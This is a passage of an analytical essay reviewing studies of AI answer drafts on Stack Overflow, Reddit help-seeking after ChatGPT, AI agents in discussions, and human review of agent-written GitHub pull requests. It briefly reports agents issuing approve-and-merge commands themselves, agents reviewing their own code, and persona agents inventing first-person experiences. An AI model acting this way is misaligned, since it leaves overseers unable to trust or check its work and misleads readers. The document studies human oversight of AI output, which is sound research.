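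Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* page describes the procedure. A question first had to meet criteria that each site could adjust. According to DevClass, these included the question's age and whether it already had an answer, and the bot's profile mentioned old unanswered questions. The model then wrote a draft, which only moderators and logged-in members with enough reputation could see. The draft carried a notice that it was private, might be wrong and needed checking. Reviewers could edit it and vote on it. Once enough of them had verified it and its score was above zero, the site published it under the name "Answer Bot".

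The company's page doesn't specify how many approvals were "enough", so a draft might have needed two or ten. DevClass took the reputation threshold for reviewers, 50 points, from the company's introductory video. A member can earn that with five upvotes on answers, whereas editing without review on Stack Overflow takes 2,000 points. A higher threshold would have left a small site with very few reviewers, but this one let people approve answers on subjects they might barely know.

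The "Answer Bot" label let readers see where an answer came from and kept members from earning reputation for text they had not written. This avoided the problem Wu and colleagues describe, in which newcomers gain points by pasting in AI answers. But when an expert spent 15 minutes repairing a draft, the upvotes went to the bot, while the expert could have earned them by writing a new answer.

### The case for the trial

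The company hoped to leave fewer questions unanswered and save people from searching several tools for help. It also thought checking a draft might be an easy first contribution for someone who had only ever read the site.

Users learned of the trial on the day it began on Web Applications, when one of them noticed the bot's account, which the company had meant only moderators to see. In the argument that followed, a staff member pointed out that people were already posting AI answers and adding to moderators' work. The staff member also argued that communities should have a tested way of using models, since models would probably improve. Comments logged in *Timeline for What is "Answer Bot" and what is it doing?* (2024) suggest that moderators across the network knew about the idea and had given plenty of feedback, but did not know that this test had started or which sites had agreed to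 it.

Critics asked why anyone able to verify an AI answer would bother, when they could write a better one themselves. This objection is strong for explanations, because a reviewer needs to know the subject to spot a plausible mistake. It is weaker for practical fixes, because someone who can't work out why a Raspberry Pi won't connect to a network can still try the suggested command and report whether it helped. The trial could therefore have used reviewers who couldn't write answers themselves, although trying a command doesn't show whether it is safe.

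### What reviewers found, and how the trial ended

A moderator of Web Applications tried the first version and published an assessment in February 2025. The moderator was optimistic at first but came to oppose any further use of the bot on the site. The drafts were long, repetitive and a poor fit for the site's standards. Checking and editing them took substantial effort even on subjects the moderator knew well, and more on unfamiliar ones. The moderator doubted that many members would be able and willing to do this work, and expected experts to lose interest in writing their own good answers.

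That last point was a prediction, and the rest was one person's experience of an early version. A staff member replied that feedback from the test sites had helped the team improve the model's instructions before more members saw the drafts. Another participant in the early test thought the model gave reasonable answers more than half the time, and that reviewing an answer generally took less time than writing one. Both participants could be right, since a reviewer can find most drafts reasonable and still spend a lot of time identifying the others.

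Choosing unanswered questions probably made reviewing harder. A question may go unanswered because few people saw it, and an AI draft could then help. But it may also be too vague to answer, or nobody on the site may know the answer, and then the site is unlikely to have anyone who can check the draft either. The company chose these questions so that the bot would not compete with people who wanted to answer, but reviewers may have received many of the drafts that were hardest to judge as a result.

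It is unclear how many drafts the bot produced or how many of them members approved. Stack Overflow later changed its *Answer Assistant* page to describe the trial in the past tense, but that version still gives no counts, end date or reason for stopping. In February 2025 a staff member guessed that the trial would very likely end without becoming a permanent feature unless it had "a massive overhaul". Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, April 2025* (2025) gives results for several other experiments from January to March but does not mention this one. This is consistent with disappointing results but doesn't establish them.

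The company did report on reviewers' time in a related trial. Its Question Assistant suggested improvements to people's draft questions, and some of those questions then went to experienced members for approval. In two experiments with control groups, Stack Overflow (2025) found no significant improvement in approval rates or average review times. The company still considered the experiments successful because of other measures, and according to the April update, the tool improved the success rate of questions by 12%. The suggestions may have made the questions better without making them quicker to review, because a reviewer still had to read and understand the whole question.

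### A course where the instructor approved every AI reply

Approval in advance went more smoothly at the University of Auckland, where one instructor did all the checking. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes a tool called AIDA that drafted replies on the discussion forum of a second-year programming course with 307 students, and examines its use over the first six weeks.

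When a student posted a question, the instructor could answer it directly or type a command to get a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4. The command could include instructions, such as to explain the problem for someone new to the software. The instructor could also search the course handouts and the previous year's forum for relevant passages and give them to the model. Students saw the draft only after the instructor had read, edited and published it.

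The instructor used AIDA on 95 of the 253 posts in the study, or 38%. More than half of the 95 published drafts needed fewer than ten edits, counting both additions and removals, and most of the edits removed text. In one case a student asked about a detail of an assignment, and the model wrote a long reply with a code example that the instructor deleted. Drafts were too long here, as on Web Applications, but an instructor who wrote the assignment can easily shorten them.

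The study has no approval rate because it covers only the 95 cases in which the instructor published something. It doesn't count the drafts the instructor discarded before trying again with better instructions. The researchers also didn't time the work, so the only evidence on time saved is the instructor's own judgement. In an interview, the instructor reported saving a lot of time on questions whose answers were somewhere in the handouts. But short replies were sometimes quicker to write by hand, and finding the right passages to give the model could be slow. The edit counts are an imperfect measure of quality, since the instructor sometimes requested a draft only to replace its text.

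Those replacements were made because AIDA could post a reply as if it came from an anonymous student. Qiao and colleagues hoped this would encourage students to help each other, and the instructor chose the option in about three quarters of requests for a draft. Students knew that the forum included an AI tool but not which posts it had written. The option therefore hid from them that a model had drafted the reply, which Answer Bot's label did disclose, and that the instructor had approved it. Both facts would have helped students decide how far to trust the reply.

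The instructor's approval was also not an independent review, because the instructor had instructed the model. An instructor who misunderstands a question may give the model misleading instructions and then approve a reply that follows them. Answer Assistant's reviewers had not instructed the model, so they had a better chance of noticing that a draft did not answer the question.

### When approval saves time

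A simple calculation helps explain why approval suited the Auckland instructor better than the Web Applications moderator. Suppose *k* people check each draft, each check takes *c* minutes including any edits, and a share *p* of the drafts are good enough to publish. The reviewers' time per published answer is then

k × c ÷ p

Approval saves time only if this is less than the time it takes to write an answer from scratch.

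Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer takes 20 minutes to write, checking an AI draft takes 8 minutes, and 60% of drafts are publishable. If one person checks each draft, each published answer takes about 13 minutes of reviewers' time, a third less than writing one. If two people must check each draft, it takes about 27 minutes, which is longer than writing one. If the drafts are also on obscure subjects, so that each check takes 15 minutes and only 30% are publishable, it takes 100 minutes.

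All three numbers were favourable for the Auckland instructor. One approval was enough, the questions were about a familiar course, and the instructor could skip the tool whenever a draft seemed unlikely to help. The instructor had to answer the students anyway, so any time saved was a gain. Answer Assistant, by contrast, sent volunteers drafts on old unanswered questions and needed several of them to agree.

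The calculation is unfair to Answer Assistant in two ways. It assumes that rejecting a draft takes as long as approving one, though a reviewer can dismiss obvious nonsense in seconds. It also compares each published draft with an answer that somebody would otherwise have written, but nobody had answered these questions. A draft that solved a problem left unanswered for three years might be worth 27 minutes of volunteers' time. The second person to check a draft may also catch what the first one missed.

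But someone has to spend those 27 minutes, and approval in advance draws on many of the same contributors who are already too few in Sun's model, unless the trial brings in reviewers who would otherwise have contributed nothing. The company hoped it would, but its page on the trial has no figures on whether this happened.

When reviewers fall behind, requiring approval keeps unchecked AI answers in a queue, where they can't mislead anyone, rather than in public view. Another month's wait does little harm if a question is already years old, but a programmer whose website is down can't wait that long and will probably ask a chatbot instead. Reviewers under pressure to clear the queue may also approve drafts they have barely read, which users raised as a concern as soon as they discovered the bot.

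### AI Assist, which answers without waiting for approval

Stack Overflow's next major AI product showed answers without waiting for a person to approve them. The product, AI Assist, is a chatbot that the company launched as a beta in mid-2025 and built into Stack Overflow that December. In the first version, a model answered the question and the software then looked for related posts. Members objected that this didn't properly credit the people whose answers the site relied on, and in September the company changed the software to look for related posts before the model answered.

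Stack Overflow (2025) told members that AI Assist now searches the network's posts first and quotes the most relevant ones, with links to their authors. A second component, which the company calls an "answer auditor", reads the question and the quotes, then adds whatever seems to be missing. The display shows which parts came from posts and which from the model. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model writes the whole answer.

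The auditor is itself a language model. In September the company said that it analysed the quotes for correctness and comprehensiveness. By December, Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) listed alternatives, structure and completeness instead. In both descriptions the model adds its own text last, and no person checks that text before the user reads it. The company uses benchmarks to compare models, but these measure how often a model is right in general and can't show whether a particular answer is right.

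Checks after the AI has answered are also limited. A user can click thumbs up or thumbs down and leave a comment for the company, or follow a link to ask the community. But the next person to ask the same question sees none of this feedback, whereas every later reader of a Stack Overflow answer can see the comments under it.

The quoted posts have been checked more, though the company overstates this by calling them "human-verified". In September, it removed posts with negative scores from the search results. That filter helps only with errors that voters recognised, so it does little about insecure code.

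AI Assist can also miss a good human answer and write its own. After the December launch, a user asked it how to attach a function to a single object in Python. Stack Overflow had had an accepted answer for 14 years, but AI Assist gave what the user described as identical code without citing a source. When the user asked for a reference, it quoted a post about something else. A staff member confirmed in replies to the December announcement (Stack Overflow, 2025) that the model answers from its training when the search finds nothing. In such cases the reader gets the model's answer without the votes, comments and competing answers posted with the original.

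Many members wanted the company to drop this fallback. The most popular reply to the September announcement proposed sending people to a suitable community when the search found nothing, rather than generating text that might be wrong. The staff member responsible answered that users prefer a chatbot to searching through results, even when they know it can make mistakes. Another member added that people who turn to an AI first are unlikely to wait days for a person to reply. Sending them to the community would bring in more questions only if they were willing to wait.

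By December, Stack Overflow (2025) had counted more than 285,000 visitors to AI Assist, and staff reported mostly positive feedback from people using it. Members voted the launch announcement down to −272. These reactions come largely from different groups, since visitors want a quick answer and the members who vote on such announcements include many of the people who write and check answers. Several members complained that readers who get a summary have no reason to open the original post and upvote it, and one asked why the site was trying to get people to ask fewer questions. The product probably explains little of the decline in questions, which was far advanced before it launched, but it lets people resolve questions privately on the site itself.

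Readers can still check AI Assist's sources, though the sources are less prominent in the redesigned test version of the site. In September 2025, Stack Overflow put them above the answer so that people would see them first. According to the company's *AI Assist Changelog* (2026), the test version moved them below the answer in February 2026.

The University of California, Berkeley, also gave students AI help without approving each reply. Qiao and colleagues summarise a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and others of the "61A Bot", a GPT-4 assistant in a large introductory programming course. The bot gave students hints while they worked on assignments and was supposed to avoid giving them the solution. Over more than 100,000 interactions, students finished their homework faster and posted noticeably less on the course forum.

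The timing fits the idea that students were taking questions to the bot privately instead of posting them, though the summary doesn't rule out other changes in the course. The teaching staff may have welcomed fewer posts, especially if the missing ones were basic questions that students ask every year. But the researchers noted that instructors could see less of what students were struggling with. An instructor who reads twenty forum posts about the same exercise can tell that it is confusing and correct it for everyone. The same pattern might appear in the bot's logs, but somebody would have to study them to find it.

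## Reddit, where requests for help did not fall

Stack Overflow collapsed, but requests for help on Reddit did not fall. Reddit is therefore the main counterexample to the idea that people stop asking strangers for help once a chatbot can answer them. It is a discussion site with thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic and moderators. Members post questions, links or remarks, and others comment and vote on them. Readers can't edit each other's answers or mark one as accepted, so peer correction relies mostly on comments and votes.

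### Practical questions compared with hobby posts

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information with 90 hobby communities. The first group includes r/legaladvice, r/tax and r/techsupport, where a good reply is usually a fact, procedure or diagnosis that a language model could also supply. Hobby communities such as r/knitting consist largely of photos, projects and chat, which a chatbot can't easily replace. Ibrahim and Zaki assigned communities to groups before calculating any results. They kept only communities that were created in 2017 or earlier and typically had at least 100 posts a month, and they chose hobby communities with a similar range of sizes.

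They then compared posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release. Using the same months removes seasonal swings, and the hobby communities show what was happening on Reddit in general.

Posts to the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise. Posting may therefore not have risen, but a fall of more than 3.4% is unlikely. On Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a fall of about 25% by the end of the same period.

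Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect was zero. For informational communities, these placebo estimates averaged almost exactly zero, which supports the comparison because it suggests the two groups were not already diverging. But the estimates ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise and varied more than the study's margin of error implies (a standard deviation of 0.062 against a standard error of 0.043, in log units). With the larger number as the standard error, the study would rule out only falls of more than about 7%. This is a rough check because the placebo periods overlap, but even the looser limit excludes a fall as large as Stack Overflow's.

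Posts to six communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). But the placebo dates showed that these communities had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop is not evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

Six months is early, so the researchers also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, when far more people used AI. Informational communities had gained 24% relative to hobby ones, or about 13% after subtracting the drift at the only placebo date available for so long a comparison. The gain was largest in early 2024 and had mostly faded by late 2025. Google changed how it presented Reddit during those years, so the gain can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone, but it does make a large hidden loss of questions unlikely.

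### Whether people still wrote the posts and comments

Steady counts could conceal a loss of human posts if AI-written ones had replaced them. To check for this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They measured how much more machine-like the average text became in informational communities than in hobby ones, without labeling any individual text as AI-written. If the software consistently scores some people's writing as machine-like, it does so in both periods, so the error cancels out.

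The share of AI text in posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities. Hiding the 8.3% fall that an earlier study had reported for Reddit's advice communities would have required a difference of about 5.1 points. The estimates are below that, but the uncertainty around most of them extends past it.

Comments matter more for correction, and they showed no relative rise in detected AI text. The estimated change was −0.5 points using Binoculars, the more accurate detector, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +2.2. This result covers only AI text that the software can recognise. The researchers had four models reply to 300 real Reddit posts and checked how often the detector scored a model's reply as more machine-like than a human comment. Binoculars did so 94% of the time for GPT-4o and 77% for DeepSeek-V3, but only 70% for GLM-5.2, compared with the 50% expected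 from guessing. GLM-5.2 came out after the sampled comments were written, so it can't have produced any of them, but DeepSeek-V3 could have.

The test also excluded comments shorter than 200 characters, which made up more than half the total in the informational communities. Many useful corrections are that short. Deleted and removed comments were missing too, so the results don't show how much AI text moderators had to remove. That work may be growing. According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), Reddit has started using AI against AI-written marketing. And if AI comments increased equally in informational and hobby communities, the comparison would not detect the increase.

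### What happened in programming communities

Six of the 26 informational communities are technical: r/AskProgramming, r/learnprogramming, r/learnpython, r/excel, r/buildapc and r/techsupport. Ibrahim and Zaki give no separate estimate for these six, so requests there could have fallen even though the overall average did not. Every community counts equally in that average, so if the six technical ones had each fallen by 10%, a 10% rise in the other 20 would have produced the same overall result.

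Individual communities did change a lot. When the researchers left out one community at a time, the estimated rise varied between about 3.6% and 7.4%. For the estimate to vary that much, one informational community must have fallen by more than a third relative to the hobby group, and another must have risen by about half. The paper doesn't identify them.

The most direct evidence on programmers comes from *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024). The researchers matched popular Stack Overflow topics with subreddits on the same technologies, then compared the change in posting around ChatGPT's release with the change over the same weeks a year earlier. Questions fell on Stack Overflow, but the subreddits showed no detectable decline.

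The data stop in March 2023 and lack the subreddits for JavaScript, jQuery and Django. Some other topics had no matching subreddit. Ibrahim and Zaki object that the study has no comparison group from the same months, so long-running trends could distort its results. A steady trend should mostly cancel out, because it appears in both years. But a subreddit whose growth happened to speed up that winter could have lost questions to ChatGPT without showing a decline.

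The two sites' counts also cover different things, since Stack Overflow's includes only questions, while Reddit's includes every kind of post, such as news links and arguments about which language to learn. A programming subreddit could therefore lose many requests for help and still look stable. This matters less for communities such as r/learnpython, which exist mainly for questions, so a separate estimate for them would be useful.

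### Do social ties explain the difference?

Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to "social fabric", meaning the bonds between members. Chatbots can supply the information people look for on Stack Overflow, but they are worse at supplying the company people also look for on Reddit. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Burtch and colleagues suggest that question sites should encourage socialising, and that expert peers could check language models' answers.

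Closer social ties are a plausible reason that requests for help did not fall on Reddit, but the study didn't test this. The researchers relied on earlier work describing Reddit's developer communities as more social. They did not measure ties between members or show that close-knit subreddits held up better than others. Stack Overflow and Reddit also differ in many other ways, any of which could account for the result.

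If social ties were the main protection, communities that offer emotional support should have held up better than those that offer facts. Ibrahim and Zaki found a change of −2% relative to hobby communities in 29 support communities, including r/GriefSupport, and +5% in informational ones. Neither change was statistically significant. The support communities had also been growing faster than the hobby ones before ChatGPT, so the researchers chose not to interpret the gap between the two groups. Still, if only sociable communities were safe, the informational ones, where people mainly want to know about subjects like tax or insurance, should have shrunk, and the study found no significant decline in them.

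An alternative explanation is that Reddit has looser rules. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that someone with a borderline question might take it to a chatbot rather than risk Stack Overflow's stricter moderation. Nobody has tested this, but it could be tested within Reddit, because some subreddits are stricter than others. In October 2026, for example, r/opensource barred AI projects and introduced rules that also stopped some solo developers from sharing their work, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). If strictness drives people to chatbots, strict subreddits should lose more questions than lenient ones on the same subject.

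The two sites may also attract different questions. *Beyond the Boolean* (2023) describes Stack Overflow as more directly about programming and Reddit as better suited to discussion. On Stack Overflow, Burtch and colleagues found the largest declines in self-contained coding topics such as Python and CSS, and much smaller ones where the answer depended on a company's own systems. In Han and colleagues' data, popular languages declined faster, which fits this pattern, although popularity explained only about 23% of the variation between languages. If Reddit gets fewer questions that a chatbot could answer without knowing the background, it would have lost less to ChatGPT even if its members were strangers to each other. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as social ties do.

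Google's licensing deal with Reddit can't explain the early results, because it dates from February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The deal may explain some of the later results.

### What Google's summaries did

In May 2024, Google began showing all its US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the search results with links to their sources. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied their effect on 105,012 subreddits. Google includes adult communities in ordinary search results but does not let AI Overviews cite them, so the team made these communities the comparison group. They used August 2024, when the feature reached six more countries, as the starting date.

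Relative to the adult communities, daily comments in subreddits that the summaries could cite rose by 12.0%, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The number of posts did not detectably change. More people were therefore joining discussions, which should help correction if some of the newcomers know the subject. The team did not examine the quality of the newcomers' comments.

Over a quarter of the estimated 12% effect comes from a decline in adult subreddits, where the average fell from 32.3 to 28.8 comments a day. The average citable subreddit rose from 105.4 to 114.5. Many adult communities mainly share images, so they are an imperfect guide to how activity on a programming forum would have changed without AI Overviews.

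Technical communities probably gained less than average. The team used a language model to separate subreddits that people mainly read for facts from those valued for opinions and experiences. The fact-focused subreddits gained about 8 comments a day and the others about 18. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, letting people ask follow-up questions on the search page, the gain fell to about 5 comments a day for both kinds. A summary with links can send readers to a discussion, but they have less reason to go if they can get their next question answered on the search page.

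The effect of the licensing deal is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in comments relative to adult communities in the 30 days after the deal. But if the deal made all of Reddit more prominent in ordinary search, both groups would have benefited, and the comparison would not show the effect. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, informational communities gained relative to hobby ones in early 2024, after the deal and before AI Overviews. This is consistent with an effect of the deal but doesn't establish one.

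### Adding AI to a discussion

Two experiments tested what happens when AI takes part in a discussion or helps people write. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss pets, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four writing aids: a chatbot, conversation starters, feedback on drafts or suggested replies. The AI did not post anything itself.

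All four aids made comments longer, and people with the chatbot or suggested replies became more willing to join online discussions. But participants thought comments in the groups with the chatbot or conversation starters were less informative and lower in quality, and all four aids led to more dislikes.

In the study, people used the chatbot to check facts in 40% of their requests about oats, the most scientific of the three topics. But when the AI offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, people chose agreement 49% of the time and disagreement only 21%. The study doesn't show how often they would have disagreed without suggestions, but a tool that lets people agree with a click could discourage them from pointing out mistakes.

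The second experiment let AI agents post. In November 2026, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine threads over four days. Three threads had only people, three added generic AI agents, and three added agents with personas, meaning an age, a gender and a writing style based on real Reddit users. An agent could post after every two human comments. Students knew that AI might take part, but its comments were not labeled.

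| | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Average number of replies each student wrote to other students | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average number each student wrote to AI agents | none possible | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The first row counts people rather than posts, and the drop is unsurprising because the agents were there to reply. The second row matters more for peer correction, because people can only correct each other by replying. It suggests that generic agents drew some replies away from other students, while persona agents did not. But people replied to each other roughly 35 times without AI and 26 times with generic AI, across three threads each. One busy thread could produce that gap, so it is weak evidence that generic agents reduce contact between people or that personas prevent this.

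Neither experiment measured whether anyone corrected an error, and Thanksgiving memories contain few errors to correct. When one student described a dog eating the holiday meal, a generic agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner. A similarly friendly question under faulty code would reduce the number of unanswered posts without anyone checking the code.

Quick replies could still help with technical problems. Chakraborty and colleagues found that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and nobody in the human-only threads got a reply that quickly. An agent that immediately asked which version of a library someone was using could get the answer before that person left, and a human expert could then give better help.

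Personas are riskier on a technical forum. In the experiment, 94% of the persona agents' comments used first-person language, often to share experiences the agents never had. Programmers give weight to comments like "this fixed it on my machine" because they report a test. If an agent made up such a report, readers would count it as independent evidence for a fix that nobody had tried.

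## Review of agent-written code on GitHub

On Stack Overflow and Reddit, people correct a wrong answer after it appears, when other readers may already have copied it. Programmers who share a project usually check each other's code before anyone uses it. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, someone who wants to change a project's code opens a pull request, which shows the proposed lines beside the ones they would replace. The project's automated tests run on the new version. Other people can comment on individual lines, and a reviewer can approve the change, ask for more work or comment without a verdict. Someone with permission, usually a maintainer, then merges the change or closes the request.

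A reviewer can keep a mistake out of the software. But each project decides whether a change needs approval, and some maintainers merge their own work without it.

Coding agents such as Devin and OpenAI's Codex now open pull requests, and review agents such as CodeRabbit comment on them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests in its first two months. A change can now reach a project's users without any person having read it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to rely on GitHub's records, which are incomplete.

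### How often people take part in reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had been reviewed only by agents, so 84% had no recorded human review.

That number is weak evidence of how reviewers treat agents, because it includes no comparison with human-written code. The team therefore also looked at repositories (where a project's code is stored) for which it had both agent-written and human-written requests. The percentages below are calculated from the team's counts.

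| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of both kinds of request. In other repositories, about 74% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, so the 61% figure depends heavily on where people use agents.

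Merge rates can mislead in the same way. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans? (2026)* compared agents' and people's changes to the files that describe a project's servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement was undisclosed and 78.9% of those from people. But within the same repository, and after adjusting for size and date, the undisclosed agents' requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's. Requests that disclosed an agent were 10.4 points less likely to be merged than people's.

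Duma and colleagues did find that people reviewed agent-written pull requests differently. Of the pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments only instructed an agent, for example to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 1.4 comments on each agent-written pull request they took part in, and 2.4 on each human-written one.

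This gap probably overstates the loss of scrutiny. A reviewer who notices that a function fails on an empty list might write "this breaks on an empty list" to a colleague and "@copilot fix the empty-list case" to an agent. Both comments correct the same mistake, but the team's software would count the second as an instruction. But it also counted comments like "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review, and these may involve no checking.

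All these figures also miss inspection that leaves no comment. A change counts as unreviewed in Duma and colleagues' data even if a maintainer read every line and ran the program before silently approving it. An hour that a programmer spends correcting an agent's code before opening the pull request is not counted either. Approval records can also overstate human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents issued commands to approve and merge changes, so a recorded approval did not show that a person had decided anything.

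### Who counts as an independent reviewer

Even with a complete record, the share of code that counts as unreviewed would depend on how review is defined. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests up to February 2026 from 2,860 projects that had both agent-written and human-written ones. Half of the agents' requests (50.2%) had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. But the share merged without any human review, averaged across projects, was similar for agents' requests (34.5%) and people's (30.5%). Reviewers can approve a change without commenting on it, which may explain part of the difference between the two measures.

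The same averages show who reviewed the rest. For an agent's request, "author" here means the person who told the agent what to do.

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

When a programmer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, whether the change was independently reviewed depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the programmer is an independent reviewer. Someone other than the author then checked 65.5% of agents' pull requests and 48% of people's, so independent review has become more common. If the agent is a tool, the programmer has only checked their own work, and independent review covers 25.4% of agent-written pull requests, about half the rate for human-written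 ones. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

The choice depends on which mistakes the review is supposed to catch. The login function described earlier used an obsolete method and ignored suspended accounts. The programmer who prompted the agent didn't write the code and may well spot the obsolete method. But if they forgot to mention suspended accounts in the instruction, they probably won't notice the omission in the code, because their review isn't independent of their own misunderstandings. A colleague could catch both mistakes, so the second reading is better for peer correction.

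*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in five repositories where the same maintainers reviewed both. Someone using an account other than the author's approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of people's. Nearly all approved requests were merged (95% of agents' and 96% of people's). Without that approval, 12% of the agents' requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's. This gap arose mostly because people merged their own requests, which affects whether it should be read as a success for human oversight.

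At Airbyte, a project for moving data between systems, another account approved 72 of 169 agent-written pull requests but only 17 of 162 human-written ones. People at Airbyte merged 136 of their own changes without approval. By this measure, the project checked agents more strictly than its own programmers. But most of the agent-written pull requests in the five repositories came from the agent Devin, and the approving account may have belonged to the person who had instructed it.

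*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. In 928 of them, an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of those the same agent had written the code. An agent that reviews its own code can catch careless errors, but it is likely to repeat a wrong assumption about what the code should do.

### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

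Agarwal and colleagues found that projects grew stricter about reviewing agents' work. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written requests. These shares pool all requests, so large projects count for more than in the averages above. The median time to merge an agent-written request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while human-written requests still took longer, at around eight hours.

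Among projects that merged some requests unread, reviewers seemed to concentrate on riskier changes. They skipped 69% of the agents' changes to tests but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed is sensible if a bad test can't break the product, but riskier if reviewers then treat passing tests as evidence that the agent's other code works. An agent that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in its test.

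Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025, comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the earliest and latest tenths of the data. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

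The team favors habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers get used to agents' code being fine and stop looking hard. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust better code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. They also rule out reviewers becoming more lenient overall, because approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months.

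But the study can't distinguish habituation from justified trust. Line comments mostly point out problems, so better code should attract fewer comments and more approvals even from reviewers who read every line. All the main agents received updates in 2025, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. Researchers could test for habituation by inserting known errors into agents' pull requests and checking whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them than they used to.

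The two studies can both be right, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone looked at a request, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did when they looked. Reviewers on a project could go from reading half of its agents' requests carefully to reading nearly all of them quickly.

Many programmers think AI agents are making code review worse. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to label claims in a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then mapped 67 supposed causes and effects by hand. In the most common account, agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim. They then understand the project less well, which makes their next review worse. The map is a set of hypotheses from people who chose to write about the subject, and some of the texts may themselves be AI-written.

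### When only AI reviews the change

Chowdhury and colleagues compared agent-written pull requests that only review agents had commented on with those that only people had commented on. From 3,109 requests with review comments, they excluded those on which a reviewer had given a verdict, because review agents in the data never gave one. Of the remainder, 281 had comments only from review agents and 1,176 only from people. Maintainers merged 45% of the requests with only agent comments and 68% of those with only human comments. They closed 35% and 22%, respectively, without merging, and the rest were still open.

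The gap in merge rates could come from which pull requests people choose to review, rather than from any benefit of human review. A busy maintainer might comment only on the requests that look promising and leave the rest to the bot. The requests with human comments would then be merged more often even if those comments improved nothing. The study did not adjust for the quality of the request, its size or the project. A low merge rate also isn't necessarily a failure of review, since some of those changes deserved rejection.

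The authors blame noisy feedback. They examined 98 requests that maintainers closed after only AI had reviewed them. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments dealt with important problems, such as crashes, security holes or design flaws. But they did not check the merged requests, which may have been just as noisy. The most common "review agent" among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, which looks for particular weaknesses and was never meant to replace a general reviewer.

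Other evidence does suggest that people find much AI feedback unhelpful. Zhong and colleagues found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that human reviewers suggested. AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so programmers adopted about as many changes from them as from human reviewers. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

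More comments from review bots don't seem to help. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. Pull requests with more bot comments tended to have less relevant comments and take longer to merge. Both links were weak, and large, complicated changes probably attract more comments and take longer to merge.

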